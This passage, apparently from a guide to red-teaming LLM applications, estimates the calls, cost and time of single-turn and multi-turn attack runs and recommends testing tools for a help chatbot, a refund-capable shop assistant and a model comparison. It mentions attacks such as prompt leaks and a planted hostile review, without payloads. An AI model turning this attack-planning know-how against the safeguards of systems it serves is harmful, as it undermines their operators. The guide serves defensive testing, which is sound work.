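If the attacks are prepared in advance and each conversation has one message, each conversation takes two model calls, one for the target's reply and one for the judge's verdict. Testing 3,000 conversations therefore takes 6,000 calls, or 3,000 if the judge searches for set words instead of using a model.

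Now suppose each conversation has six turns, with an attacker model writing every message and a judge checking every reply. Each turn takes three calls:

3,000 × 6 × 3 = 54,000 calls

This is nine times as many for the same 200 cases. If the tool stops a conversation once an attack succeeds, this number is a maximum, and testing a very weak assistant takes fewer than testing a strong one.

The maximum may be higher than 54,000 calls for an application with tools. When the shop's assistant looks up an order, it typically needs one model call to request the lookup and another to write the reply. If that happened at every turn, each turn would take four calls and the maximum would be 72,000.

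The calls also get longer, because the target usually receives the whole conversation again at every turn. If every message is the same length, the target processes one message at the first turn, three at the second and 11 at the sixth. Over six turns, it processes 36 times as much conversation as it would for a single message. The system prompt is also sent again at every turn, though some providers charge less for repeated text.

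At an assumed average of $0.002 per call, 6,000 calls would cost $12 and 54,000 would cost $108. The real gap would be wider because the later calls are longer. At two seconds per call, the runs would take about 3.3 and 30 hours if calls were made one at a time. With 20 conversations running at once, they would take about 10 and 90 minutes, provided the shop's service and its model provider allow that much traffic.

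Most companies could easily afford either bill, and people's time may well cost more. If the judge flags 5% of the 3,000 conversations and a person spends two minutes checking each, the work takes five hours, and six-turn conversations probably take longer than two minutes to read. Usage limits can matter too. The large run sends 18,000 messages to the target, which would exceed the free edition of Promptfoo's limit of 10,000 probes a month if each message counts as a probe.

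The shop could run all 200 cases as prepared single messages, then use six-turn attacks only on the 20 that could cost it the most. The six-turn attacks would take 20 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 5,400 calls, bringing the total to 11,400. That is about a fifth of the full multi-turn run, and most of what the shop would skip is long conversations about minor failures.

### A small team's chatbot

Suppose a small software company has a chatbot that answers questions using the company's public help pages. The chatbot can't see customer records or take any action. The worst likely failures are offensive text, a false statement about the product and a leaked system prompt. The team has no security specialist and can spend about a day on testing.

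promptmap2 is a reasonable start while the team is still writing the system prompt. SourceForge lists more than 50 ready-made rules, so five tries of each make about 250 attacks, or 500 model calls with the judge. The team doesn't need to worry about the GPL licence if it only runs the tool. The lack of changes in 2026 matters more, because promptmap2 won't test for newer attacks.

Promptfoo is the better choice for continued use. The team can describe the chatbot, write a few rules in plain language and rerun the saved tests after each change. Most of the information the team would send to Promptfoo's servers is already public, so privacy is a smaller concern here. The system prompt is not public, but the team can leave it out of the description. PyRIT could do the same job, but setting it up would probably take most of the day.

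### The shop's assistant with refunds

The shop's first criterion is whether a tool can attack the assistant through the shop's own chat service and whether the judge can receive the refund record. Microsoft says PyRIT can connect over HTTP, WebSockets or a browser. Garak supports HTTP and WebSockets. Promptfoo can use a short script that adds the payment record to each reply.

Promptfoo seems the best fit for a shop with developers but no red team, mainly because its custom policies can cover the 30-day limit and its exceptions. If the shop can't send test data to Promptfoo's servers, Giskard's scenarios are a good alternative, although the developer has to write more of the test.

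A shop that employs a security tester should consider PyRIT instead, because the tester can use it to plant a hostile review and can write a scorer that reads the payment records. Either way, the developer should also test the refund function directly, without a model.

garak is worth one run before launch to find well-known weaknesses, but a clean result says little about refunds. FuzzyAI and CyberSecEval add even less here. After launch, the shop can replay its confirmed attacks on every change and generate new ones about once a month, or sooner if it changes the model or gives the assistant another tool.

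### A company comparing models

A company choosing among four models before it builds anything has no application to describe yet, so tailored attacks are less useful. The most important criterion is testing every model with the same attacks under the same conditions.

garak is the natural choice, with one version and one set of probes for all four models. If the product will write code, CyberSecEval adds tests of insecure programming. Because developers may have trained their models on published attacks, the company should also write some private ones and run them on every model.

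Detecting small differences between models takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from an 8% one, the company needs about 1,050 independent attempts on each model. Repeats of the same prompt count for less than independent attempts.

The company should also add a multi-turn test, since Conley and Chang found that models rank differently on single messages than on longer conversations. The attacker model and the judge should both come from a provider that isn't in the comparison. This avoids one conflict of interest and the problem Orq ran into, where an attacker from the target's own model family may have produced weaker attacks.

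Finally, a person should label a sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. If two models still have similar results, the company can choose between them on price or quality and save the rest of its testing budget for the finished application.
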